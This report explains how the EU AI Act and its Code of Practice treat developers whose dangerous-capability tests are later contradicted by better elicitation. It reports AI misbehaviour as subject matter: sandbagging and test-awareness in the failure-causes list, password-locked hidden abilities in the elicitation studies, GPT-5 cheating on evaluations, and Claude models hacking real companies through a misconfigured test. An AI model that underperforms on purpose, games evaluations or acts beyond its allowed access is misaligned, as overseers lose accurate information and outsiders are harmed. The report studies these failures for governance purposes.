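# Codes of practice as evidence of conformity when later tests contradict an AI developer's results

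## What is at issue when a later test contradicts a developer's result?

Companies that build advanced AI models usually test them for dangerous capabilities before release. They may measure how well a model breaks into computer networks or how much it helps a novice make a biological weapon. The developer decides what score would count as dangerous, runs the test, and releases the model if the score stays below that level. In the European Union, an official code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable models should do this, and a developer that follows the code can cite its adherence to show that it has met its legal duties. But someone else may later test the same model with better methods and find the capability above the developer's own danger level. Regulators and courts then have to decide how much weight to give the developer's adherence to the code, given that its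 conclusion was wrong.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives its model 100 hacking exercises and treats 50 solved exercises as its danger level. The model solves 30, so the developer reports that it lacks the dangerous capability and releases it. Six months later, a university group gives the same model the same exercises, but with better software tools and ten attempts at each instead of one. The model solves 62. Neither group cheated, the model did not change, and both scores are accurate. The developer's mistake was to infer that the model could not solve 50 exercises because it solved only 30 in the developer's test.

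### Why a test cannot prove that an ability is absent

The two scores differ because of elicitation, the technical work that brings out the full capability a model can reach, such as better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training (fine-tuning). Under-elicitation means doing too little of this work and so reporting less capability than the model has.

The two results are asymmetric because a test score gives only a lower bound on what the model can score. Let C be the highest score the model could reach by any method realistically open to a user, and let s be its score in one test. The test used one of those methods, so apart from measurement error s cannot be higher than C. A score of 62 therefore means that C is at least 62, which is above the danger level of 50. A score of 30 means only that C is at least 30, so C could still be 35 or 90. To prove that C is below 50, a tester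 would have to try every available method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

A low score is still evidence against a high C, but the strength of that evidence depends on the effort put into getting a higher score. If a skilled team spends months trying to get a model to score above 50 and fails, a high C is much less likely than if the team had tried for only an afternoon. This is why rules on testing have to address elicitation.

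A high score can mislead too. The answers to the exercises may have leaked into the model's training data, or the grading software may accept wrong solutions. The exercises may also not resemble real attacks closely enough. Deciding what is "realistically open to a user" also takes judgement. If the later testers spent heavily on fine-tuning, the developer could fairly object that they had added some of the ability themselves. A developer may therefore have good grounds to dispute a contradicting result, so somebody has to check the later test as carefully as the first one.

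It also matters whether the university group used a technique that every competent tester knew when the model came out or one that researchers invented four months later. The score is 62 in either case, but the developer's conduct looks much worse in the first.

### What EU law requires of the developer

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, governs this situation in Europe. Lawmakers at first meant to regulate only applications of AI, but added the underlying models after ChatGPT launched in 2022 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The Act calls these general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as AI models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. Under the Act, the "provider" of such a model is whoever develops it, or has it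 developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name.

Only providers of models with systemic risk must test for large-scale dangers. Systemic risk is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from a model's wide reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control over the AI.

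The law presumes that a model belongs to this most capable class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. Under-elicitation could do harm at this stage, since a provider might use weak test results to argue that the stricter duties should not apply to its model.

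Article 55(1) of the Act contains those stricter duties. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. In plain words, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes attacking the model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and document that adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
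- keep track of serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
- protect the model and the physical equipment it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to evaluate matters most when a later test contradicts the developer. It covers how the provider tests and does not require the result to be correct. Compliance therefore depends almost entirely on the meaning of "state of the art", which none of the 68 definitions in Article 3 covers. On this wording, a provider whose methods were as good as anyone's could miss a capability and still have complied. The second duty, to assess and mitigate risks, depends heavily on the first in practice, because a developer that believes its model can solve only 30 exercises will plan its safeguards for a model of that strength.

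Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they have met these duties. They may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. They may comply with a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that comply with one have a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that they meet the duties the standard covers unless the contrary is shown. Or they may demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

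### Dates and signatories

The rules arrived in stages, and the date on which a developer released its model affects which of them apply.

- **10 July 2025.** The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts. Its Safety and Security chapter deals with the duties in Article 55.
- **2 August 2025.** The duties began to apply to newly released models. The Commission could not yet fine anyone under the Act's rules for these models, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises their providers, treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.
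- **27 July 2026.** Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, entered into force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and wider supervisory powers for the AI Office, and lists no change to the four duties above.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of these models, including the power to fine, began to apply.
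- **2 August 2027.** Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date, under the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

If the developer in the example released its model in March 2025, it still has time to bring its testing up to the legal standard. If it released the model in October 2025, the duties applied from the day of release, though the Commission gained the power to enforce them only ten months later. Enforcement has begun. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

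Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that providers that sign and adhere to it will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few signatories whose models carry systemic risk.

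xAI signed that chapter and no other. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules, but where dangerous capabilities are concerned it stands in the same position as OpenAI or Google. Meta refused to sign. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, a commentary by an organisation that contributed to the drafting, puts the refusal down to Meta's concern that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek do not appear on the list either. A refusal does not release a company from Article 55. If Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it owes the same four duties and has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

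### Infringement, corrective measure and fine

The Commission may find that the developer broke a duty. It may also require the developer to make the model safer or take it off the market, and it may impose a fine. These consequences have different legal conditions, and any of them can happen without the others. People who ask whether the Code "protects" a developer often fail to distinguish them.

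A finding of infringement concerns the developer's conduct, and the duty to evaluate is about methods. The later score of 62 is therefore good evidence of a breach if ten attempts and better tools were part of the state of the art when the developer ran its test with one attempt and weaker tools, but poor evidence if the better tools appeared only after the release. The duty to assess and mitigate risks may reach further, because it covers risks that stem from the use of a model as well as from its development. If a developer tested properly but then learned of the 62 and did nothing, it could arguably be in breach from that point on.

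Corrective measures have a different basis. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The article does not mention intent or negligence, and risk-reducing measures depend only on the danger, so the Commission could require new safeguards from a developer whose testing was faultless. The matter may also be settled in a structured dialogue, where the provider offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding.

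Urgent cases have a stricter condition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs evaluations and fine proceedings, allows interim measures before such proceedings open, up to keeping a model off the market. The Commission can take these measures only if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that a breach appears likely at first sight. The developer's conduct therefore matters again, even though the aim is to prevent harm. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly, or if it closed the case based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A later test could provide either ground for reopening.

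Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if it finds that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". Suppose the developer in the example had used testing software from a respected contractor, and a hidden fault in the software had cut off the model's attempts too early. The developer's evaluation might fall short of the state of the art, and the Commission might record an infringement, but the developer could argue that it had not been negligent and so should not be fined.

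A developer that did nothing wrong before release could still be fined, because failing to comply with a measure under Article 93 is itself a ground for a fine. This could happen if the Commission required the developer to restrict the model after the later test and it deliberately carried on selling. Article 101 mentions codes of practice only to require the Commission to take a provider's commitments under a code into account when setting the amount of the fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and only that court can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

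## How often do later tests find capabilities that developers missed?

Nobody knows the rate. To calculate it, someone would have to retest many released models with better methods and compare the scores with those the developers reported. Outsiders seldom can, because developers rarely publish enough detail for an exact rerun and often replace a model within months. Experiments do show that better elicitation often raises a model's score by a large amount. In a few documented cases, someone has also questioned or revised a developer's published result. In most of the recent cases, critics reexamined the existing evidence without retesting the model.

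### How much better elicitation can add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training. These included better prompts, software that lets the model work in several steps, ways of picking the best of many answers, and tools such as a web browser. Different techniques help with different tasks, so the reviewers converted the improvements into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the training computation to get the same improvement. If a technique raises a model's score on a test from 40 to 55, and reaching 55 without it would take five times the training computation, the gain is 5.

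Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review contained no new experiments, and researchers mostly publish techniques that worked, so a technique picked at random would probably do less well. But the best technique matters more for safety than the average one, because an attacker can choose which one to use.

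Scores on one set of hacking tests rose sharply within two months. In April 2024 researchers at Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which includes tests of exploiting memory errors in small programs, and the models they tried did badly. In June Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google, reported in *Project Naptime* that they had run the same tests with a different set-up. They gave the model a debugger, a code browser and a Python interpreter, let it reason at length, and allowed many attempts. The top score rose from 0.05 to the maximum of 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the advanced memory corruption tests. The first buffer overflow score was therefore far below the limit for models of that generation, although better elicitation may not explain the whole gain, because the two teams did not test an identical set of models.

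Allowing a model more attempts can by itself greatly increase the chance that it solves an exercise. If a model solves an exercise with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it solves the exercise at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.05, this probability is 5% with one attempt, 23% with five, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model often repeats the same mistake, so the true gain is usually smaller. But an attacker can normally tell whether a hack has worked and can keep trying until it does, so a score from single attempts is a poor guide to the danger.

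These comparisons can't show how much even the better method missed, because nobody knows the model's true maximum. Some researchers get round this by training a model to hide an ability they know it has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the full ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. When they had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, further training often worked, but less reliably. That could become a problem once models can do things that no human can demonstrate.

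In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to recover and compared several methods of recovering it. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a code-writing task. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it. A developer that relies on prompts could therefore get an accurate result for one task and miss an ability in another, and would be unable to tell from the scores which result was accurate. The researchers in both studies hid the abilities on purpose, so their results show which methods can recover a hidden ability, but not how often ordinary training leaves one hidden.

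### What developers and outside testers actually do

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the elicitation methods that eight developers had reported for their main 2025 models against the Code's standard. Three of the eight had reported any. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described tools, agent software, prompts improved after studying failures, and up to five attempts per question in a virology test. It also used "helpful-only" versions of the model, which do not refuse dangerous requests. In hacking tests, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts for GPT-5, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

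Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are listed as "Not Mentioned". They may have done the work without publishing it, so the comparison is a better measure of disclosure than of effort. The three companies that did report are also hard to compare. By the formula above, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would score 46% with OpenAI's 12 attempts and 92% with the number of attempts at the top of Google's range. OpenAI also listed custom training among its methods but did not say which tests used it.

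*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often get only "black-box" access, which lets them send the model prompts and read its answers but not fine-tune it or look inside it. They also get little time. Apollo, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who must wait for the public release also face refusals and usage limits, which can hide what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access would reduce the number of missed capabilities. They do not measure by how much, but their argument fits the finding that fine-tuning sometimes reveals capabilities that prompting does not. The people best placed to find missed capabilities therefore work for the developer, so a lack of contradicting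 results from outside is weak evidence that the developer missed nothing.

A developer can also miss a capability because its tests do not cover it. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used public benchmarks (standard test sets) by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists. They checked this sorting against 597 questions that human experts had labelled. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

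The choice of benchmarks helps explain the zero. Two benchmarks supplied 89% of the questions, one a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects and the other a test of social bias, and neither format could show whether a model can copy itself. The researchers also left out coding benchmarks, and their six do not include the specialised tests that developers run in-house. They therefore conclude only that public benchmarks are not enough on their own to show compliance. A developer that relied on them would have no score for some of the most serious risks, so later tests of those risks would have no earlier result to contradict.

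### Published results that others disputed or revised

The closest recent case involves Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and concerns how much Anthropic's models speed up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's policy that has two conditions. The company's overall capabilities must be improving, or it must expect them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

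In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, about three months after the public statement. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

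On paper the figures do not conflict, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR worked from records and interviews without testing the unreleased models, so it had not elicited anything new. The disagreement came from different interpretations of the same imprecise evidence. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis, benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" it. In real disputes, measurements may often be too imprecise to show whether the developer or its critics are right about a threshold.

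Readers cannot settle the question themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that later evidence supported a conclusion Anthropic had not adequately justified. Anthropic had claimed in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. It had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of information that emerged after the release, including METR's own tests, which indicated that the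 model could not do such research in key fields. Counting contradictions alone would therefore not show how often developers test badly, because a poorly supported result can still be right.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed a different claim in the August report. The claim was that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training.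 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

If the capability tests missed something, the main reason for calling the risk low would no longer hold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

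Anthropic has also corrected one of its own published figures, although it was a count of incidents rather than a capability score. During hacking evaluations, Claude models had broken into real companies' systems because a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three such incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported four. The first scan had missed a set of transcripts that staff found while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as serious. As with a low capability score, the failure to find others is stronger evidence after the second, far larger search.

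None of these recent cases matches the hypothetical one, in which outsiders rerun a developer's test on an unchanged model and raise the score from 30 to 62. *Project Naptime* comes closest, but no developer had used the first score to justify releasing a model.

### Why later results are becoming harder to interpret

As models improve, it takes longer and more expensive tests to show that they lack a capability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of the "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human if a model can complete it half the time. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that multiplies it by ten in a year.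 A developer that keeps using last year's tests will soon find that its model solves nearly all of them, and the results will then be of little use for finding the model's limit.

Longer tasks take more labor to prepare because people have to do them too, so that testers know how hard they are. Fifty 32-hour tasks, each done by two people, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. Some abilities are also hard to grade automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A low score like this depends on a few graders' opinions, so a later team with different graders could reach a different result without getting better work from the model.

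A change in the analysis can change a model's score after testing has ended. METR bases its human time for each task on the people who completed it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with failed human attempts included, which makes the tasks count as harder. The models' horizons rose by 28–47%, although their answers were the same. A published horizon of 20 hours would become about 26 to 29 hours. If a developer had set its danger level at 24 hours, this correction alone would put the model above it. The trend is more robust than any single figure, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

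### Five causes of a contradiction

A later test result may contradict the developer's for any of five reasons, and several may apply at once. Which reasons apply affects whether the developer was negligent, and so whether the Commission can fine it.

1. The developer ran its test carelessly. Grading software may reject correct answers, a time limit may cut the model off too early, or staff may miscount the results, as Anthropic did with its survey. A later team can then get a higher score by running the same method properly. This is the easiest cause to prove if the developer kept its logs, because anyone with access can look for the error.

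2. The developer left a known method unused. It may have allowed one attempt where other developers allowed ten, or relied on prompts when it could have fine-tuned. Cost and release deadlines are obvious motives. To establish this cause, an investigator has to show that competent testers already used the method when the developer ran its test. That is difficult while many developers publish nothing about how they elicit capabilities.

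3. Someone invented the better method after the release. The developer could not have used it, but it could have expected that something of the kind would appear, given how much such techniques had added before. The line between a new method and an old one is often blurred. Debuggers and repeated attempts were both familiar before 2024, for example, and *Project Naptime* combined them in a way that suited language models.

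4. The model underperformed when the developer tested it. A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, or it may simply not make a full effort. In reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the concern that such awareness weakens test results. Testers can look for signs of it. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped its evaluators conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The same review caught many cases of the model cheating, which can make a score too high. This kind of check depends on the model writing its reasoning down, and on that reasoning being honest.

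5. The model or its tools changed. The developer may have updated the model under the same name, or connected it to a browser or a code interpreter that it lacked during the test. Both results can then be correct, because they describe different systems. If the developer made the change, it had a reason to test again. If a customer or a stranger built the tool, the case is hard to tell apart from a method invented later, since in both the model itself is the same as on the day of its release.

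## Can a developer follow the EU Code and still miss a capability?

A signatory can test exactly as the Code requires and still get a score well below what its model can reach. Lawyers would call most of the Code's testing rules duties of method, which require competent work, as opposed to duties of result, which require a particular outcome. A surgeon normally has a duty of method and has not broken it just because the patient dies. But the method the Code requires is demanding and continues after release. The developer in the hypothetical case, whose model solved 30 exercises in its own test and 62 in the university's, could therefore have broken the Code even though it had no duty to get an accurate result.

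### From danger level to release

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides its Safety and Security chapter into ten commitments, and these into numbered Measures. A signatory begins by writing a Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risks. Under Measure 4.1 it normally sets "risk tiers", measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model must not have reached. The danger level of 50 solved exercises would be such a tier.

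Signatories choose their own tiers and have to justify them. The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers, includes a tier for hacking. A model reaches that tier when it has a 50% chance of solving problems that would take a median human expert eight hours.

Before release, the signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats these steps. It then gives the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the day of release.

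During development, signatories also run lighter tests, which need not meet the full standard, to find out when they should look more closely. Under METR's template, they would run these tests at each doubling of effective compute (training computation adjusted for efficiency gains) and at other points.

### What an adequate test involves

Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", including open-ended testing for behaviour nobody predicted. Appendix 3 gives the details, starting with scientific rigour. A result has internal validity if it is as accurate as possible within the test setting. Large samples, repeated runs and close reading of transcripts can help to show this. A result has external validity if it is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. A test is reproducible if other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code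 and conditions. The score of 30 could be accurate and reproducible but lack external validity, because real attackers may have better tools than the developer gave the model.

Appendix 3.2 requires the signatory's elicitation techniques to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose. Examples of these techniques include more computing time, better supporting software and tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

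At a minimum, the signatory must also match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in its risk scenarios, and test under the conditions in which it expects people to use the model. If the signatory knows that customers connect similar models to certain tools, and it cannot rule out the same use of its own model, it must test with equivalent tools.

The developer in the example would struggle to meet the first of these requirements. Attackers can usually retry, so a single attempt at each exercise does not match what even an ordinary attacker could do. The developer might reply that in its scenario, defenders would catch the attacker after one failure. Signatories do write their own scenarios, but the developer would need evidence for this one and would still have a general duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation.

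Under Appendix 3.4, the testing team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, which a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field can indicate. The team needs adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to repeat its tests, and engineers to find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate testing time for most risks and methods.

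Under Appendix 3.5, qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The signatory does not need them if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe. It may also proceed without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

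The AI Office is still discussing which external evaluators count as qualified. It wants to score them on their qualifications and independence, and in July 2026 it put a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, the Office's views may change as the field develops.

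### Why an honest miss is possible

Suppose the developer had allowed ten attempts at each exercise, fine-tuned the model, given it the best tools then available and brought in outside evaluators for a full month. The model still solved only 30 exercises. Four months later, a researcher invented a technique that raised the score to 62. The developer would have missed the capability without departing from Appendix 3.

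The Code's wording supports the reading that a developer can comply and still miss a capability. Developers must *minimise* the risk of under-elicitation, which implies that some risk will remain. The glossary defines elicitation as work that helps testers measure the capabilities that "can likely be attained", and "likely" allows for abilities that a good tester had no reason to expect.

The chapter can also be read more strictly, because some of its phrases sound like duties of result. Signatories must justify how their tiers *ensure* that each risk is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, they must take appropriate measures to ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable" before they proceed. Someone could therefore argue that a model able to solve 62 exercises was never acceptable, so releasing it broke the Code, whatever the developer believed at the time.

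That argument is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.2, which lets a signatory release a model if it has *determined* that the risks are acceptable. The signatory can only determine this from the information it has at the time. Measure 4.1 also requires signatories to allow for under-elicitation, which would make little sense if every case of it were already a breach.

The chapter contains some duties of result. The Model Report must describe how the signatory elicited the model's capabilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A signatory that leaves these out has broken the Code even if its evaluation score was correct.

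### How the Code allows for error

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to apply a safety margin when they compare a result with a tier. The margin must allow for possible under-elicitation and for improvements in the model's capabilities after the test. Signatories must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been and how people might get round the safeguards. The margin has to be "appropriate", but the Code does not fix its size.

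One simple way to apply a margin would be to multiply the score by the factor by which better methods might plausibly raise it. The developer would treat the model as below the danger level only if the result is still below that level. With a score of 30 and a danger level of 50, the factor would have to be less than about 1.67.

The university's result corresponds to a factor of about 2.07. In *Project Naptime*, a better set-up raised one hacking score about threefold and another twentyfold. A developer that knew of those results and had tested with weak tools and single attempts would struggle to defend a factor as low as 1.67. One that had already used comparable tools could expect a smaller rise and so defend a smaller margin. Setting the margin is separate from running the test, so a developer could test well and still set its margin too low.

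Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what margin the signatory used. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The developer in the example might have written that its reasoning would fail if anyone scored above 50 using tools available to ordinary users. A signatory has some incentive to keep this list vague but gains little from this, because it may also have to revise the report in response to other kinds of evidence.

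Measure 3.5 requires signatories to collect information after release about what their models can do in practice. Possible methods include user feedback, bug bounties and work with independent researchers. At a July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, the Office presented another method: analysing how people use a model. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes this as a complement to testing before release.

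Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both where it exists. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A university group could use this route to produce a result like the 62. But Measure 3.5 does not expressly include permission for fine-tuning, which has sometimes revealed abilities that prompting missed.

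Measure 7.6 then applies to a contradicting result. It requires signatories to update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasoning. Examples include a serious incident, a change in the model's tools, any sign that the assessment was materially inaccurate, and a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation methods. A new technique could therefore oblige a developer to revisit its report before anyone has tried the technique on its model.

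The update also requires the developer to repeat the full risk assessment, so a developer that ignores the later result of 62 is no longer following the Code, however good its original test was.

The new assessment does not have to lead to withdrawal. If the risks are no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risks again. The Framework should already describe the safeguards for each tier, so a developer with strong safeguards ready might be able to keep selling a model that scores 62.

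Some developers' frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let a company advance its models because competitors have already deployed potentially unsafe ones. According to CADE, the AI Office said at the July meeting that signatories should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

### When a developer may rely on an earlier model

Appendix 2 lightens several duties for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A reference model must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The signatory must also know enough about how the reference model works, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

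The new model then has to meet conditions of its own:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The signatory knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

The signatory must allow a wide enough margin for measurement error and missing information. If the new model qualifies for a risk, the signatory does not need to use outside evaluators for that risk before release or give them access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the signatory also does not need to update its report every six months.

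This arrangement saves unnecessary work, but it can pass a mistake from one model to the next. Suppose the developer treats its first model, which scored 30, as a safe reference, then releases a second model that scores 29 and skips the outside tests for it. When the university gets 62 from the first, the result casts doubt on both models. The second might even be more dangerous, since models with equal scores on a quick benchmark may respond differently to fine-tuning.

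Once the first model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another safe reference or do everything it had skipped. Measure 7.6 still applies during those six months, so the developer must also update the second model's own report within a reasonable time if the 62 materially undermines the reasoning in it. The appendix leaves open who decides that a reference has lost its status, and therefore when the six months begin.

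Models from before July 2025 are especially questionable as references. They qualify without having gone through the Code's assessment, so a developer may know little about what capabilities better elicitation would reveal in them.

### Terms that remain open

Much depends on how the Code defines "state of the art". Its glossary describes this as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what providers of the most capable models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks. A developer therefore cannot defend its test simply by showing that its competitors tested in the same way. The standard also keeps rising, because a technique becomes best practice once most providers adopt it, and the state of the art must then go beyond it.

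It is less clear which techniques count as part of the forefront. Companies can hardly be expected to use a technique that another company keeps secret, but a technique published in a paper the week before a release is a harder case. Recital (a) allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This exception is of little help to the developer of a model near a dangerous level of capability, since a low score on a weak test rules out very little. It could matter more for a model far behind the leading ones.

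Charnock and colleagues have tried to define the standard more concretely for outside evaluators. They equate best practice with prompt-only access that includes versions without safeguards, and the state of the art with access that also allows fine-tuning. Full access to a model's internals would go beyond both. They consider prompt-only access the minimum the Code permits, suitable for minor updates or low-risk models.

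For a powerful new model, that minimum is hard to defend. Outside evaluations must also meet Appendix 3, which requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation and gives fine-tuning as an example. The Code gives 20 business days only as an example, although Charnock and colleagues treat it as a minimum requirement. A signatory that allowed much less would still need a good reason.

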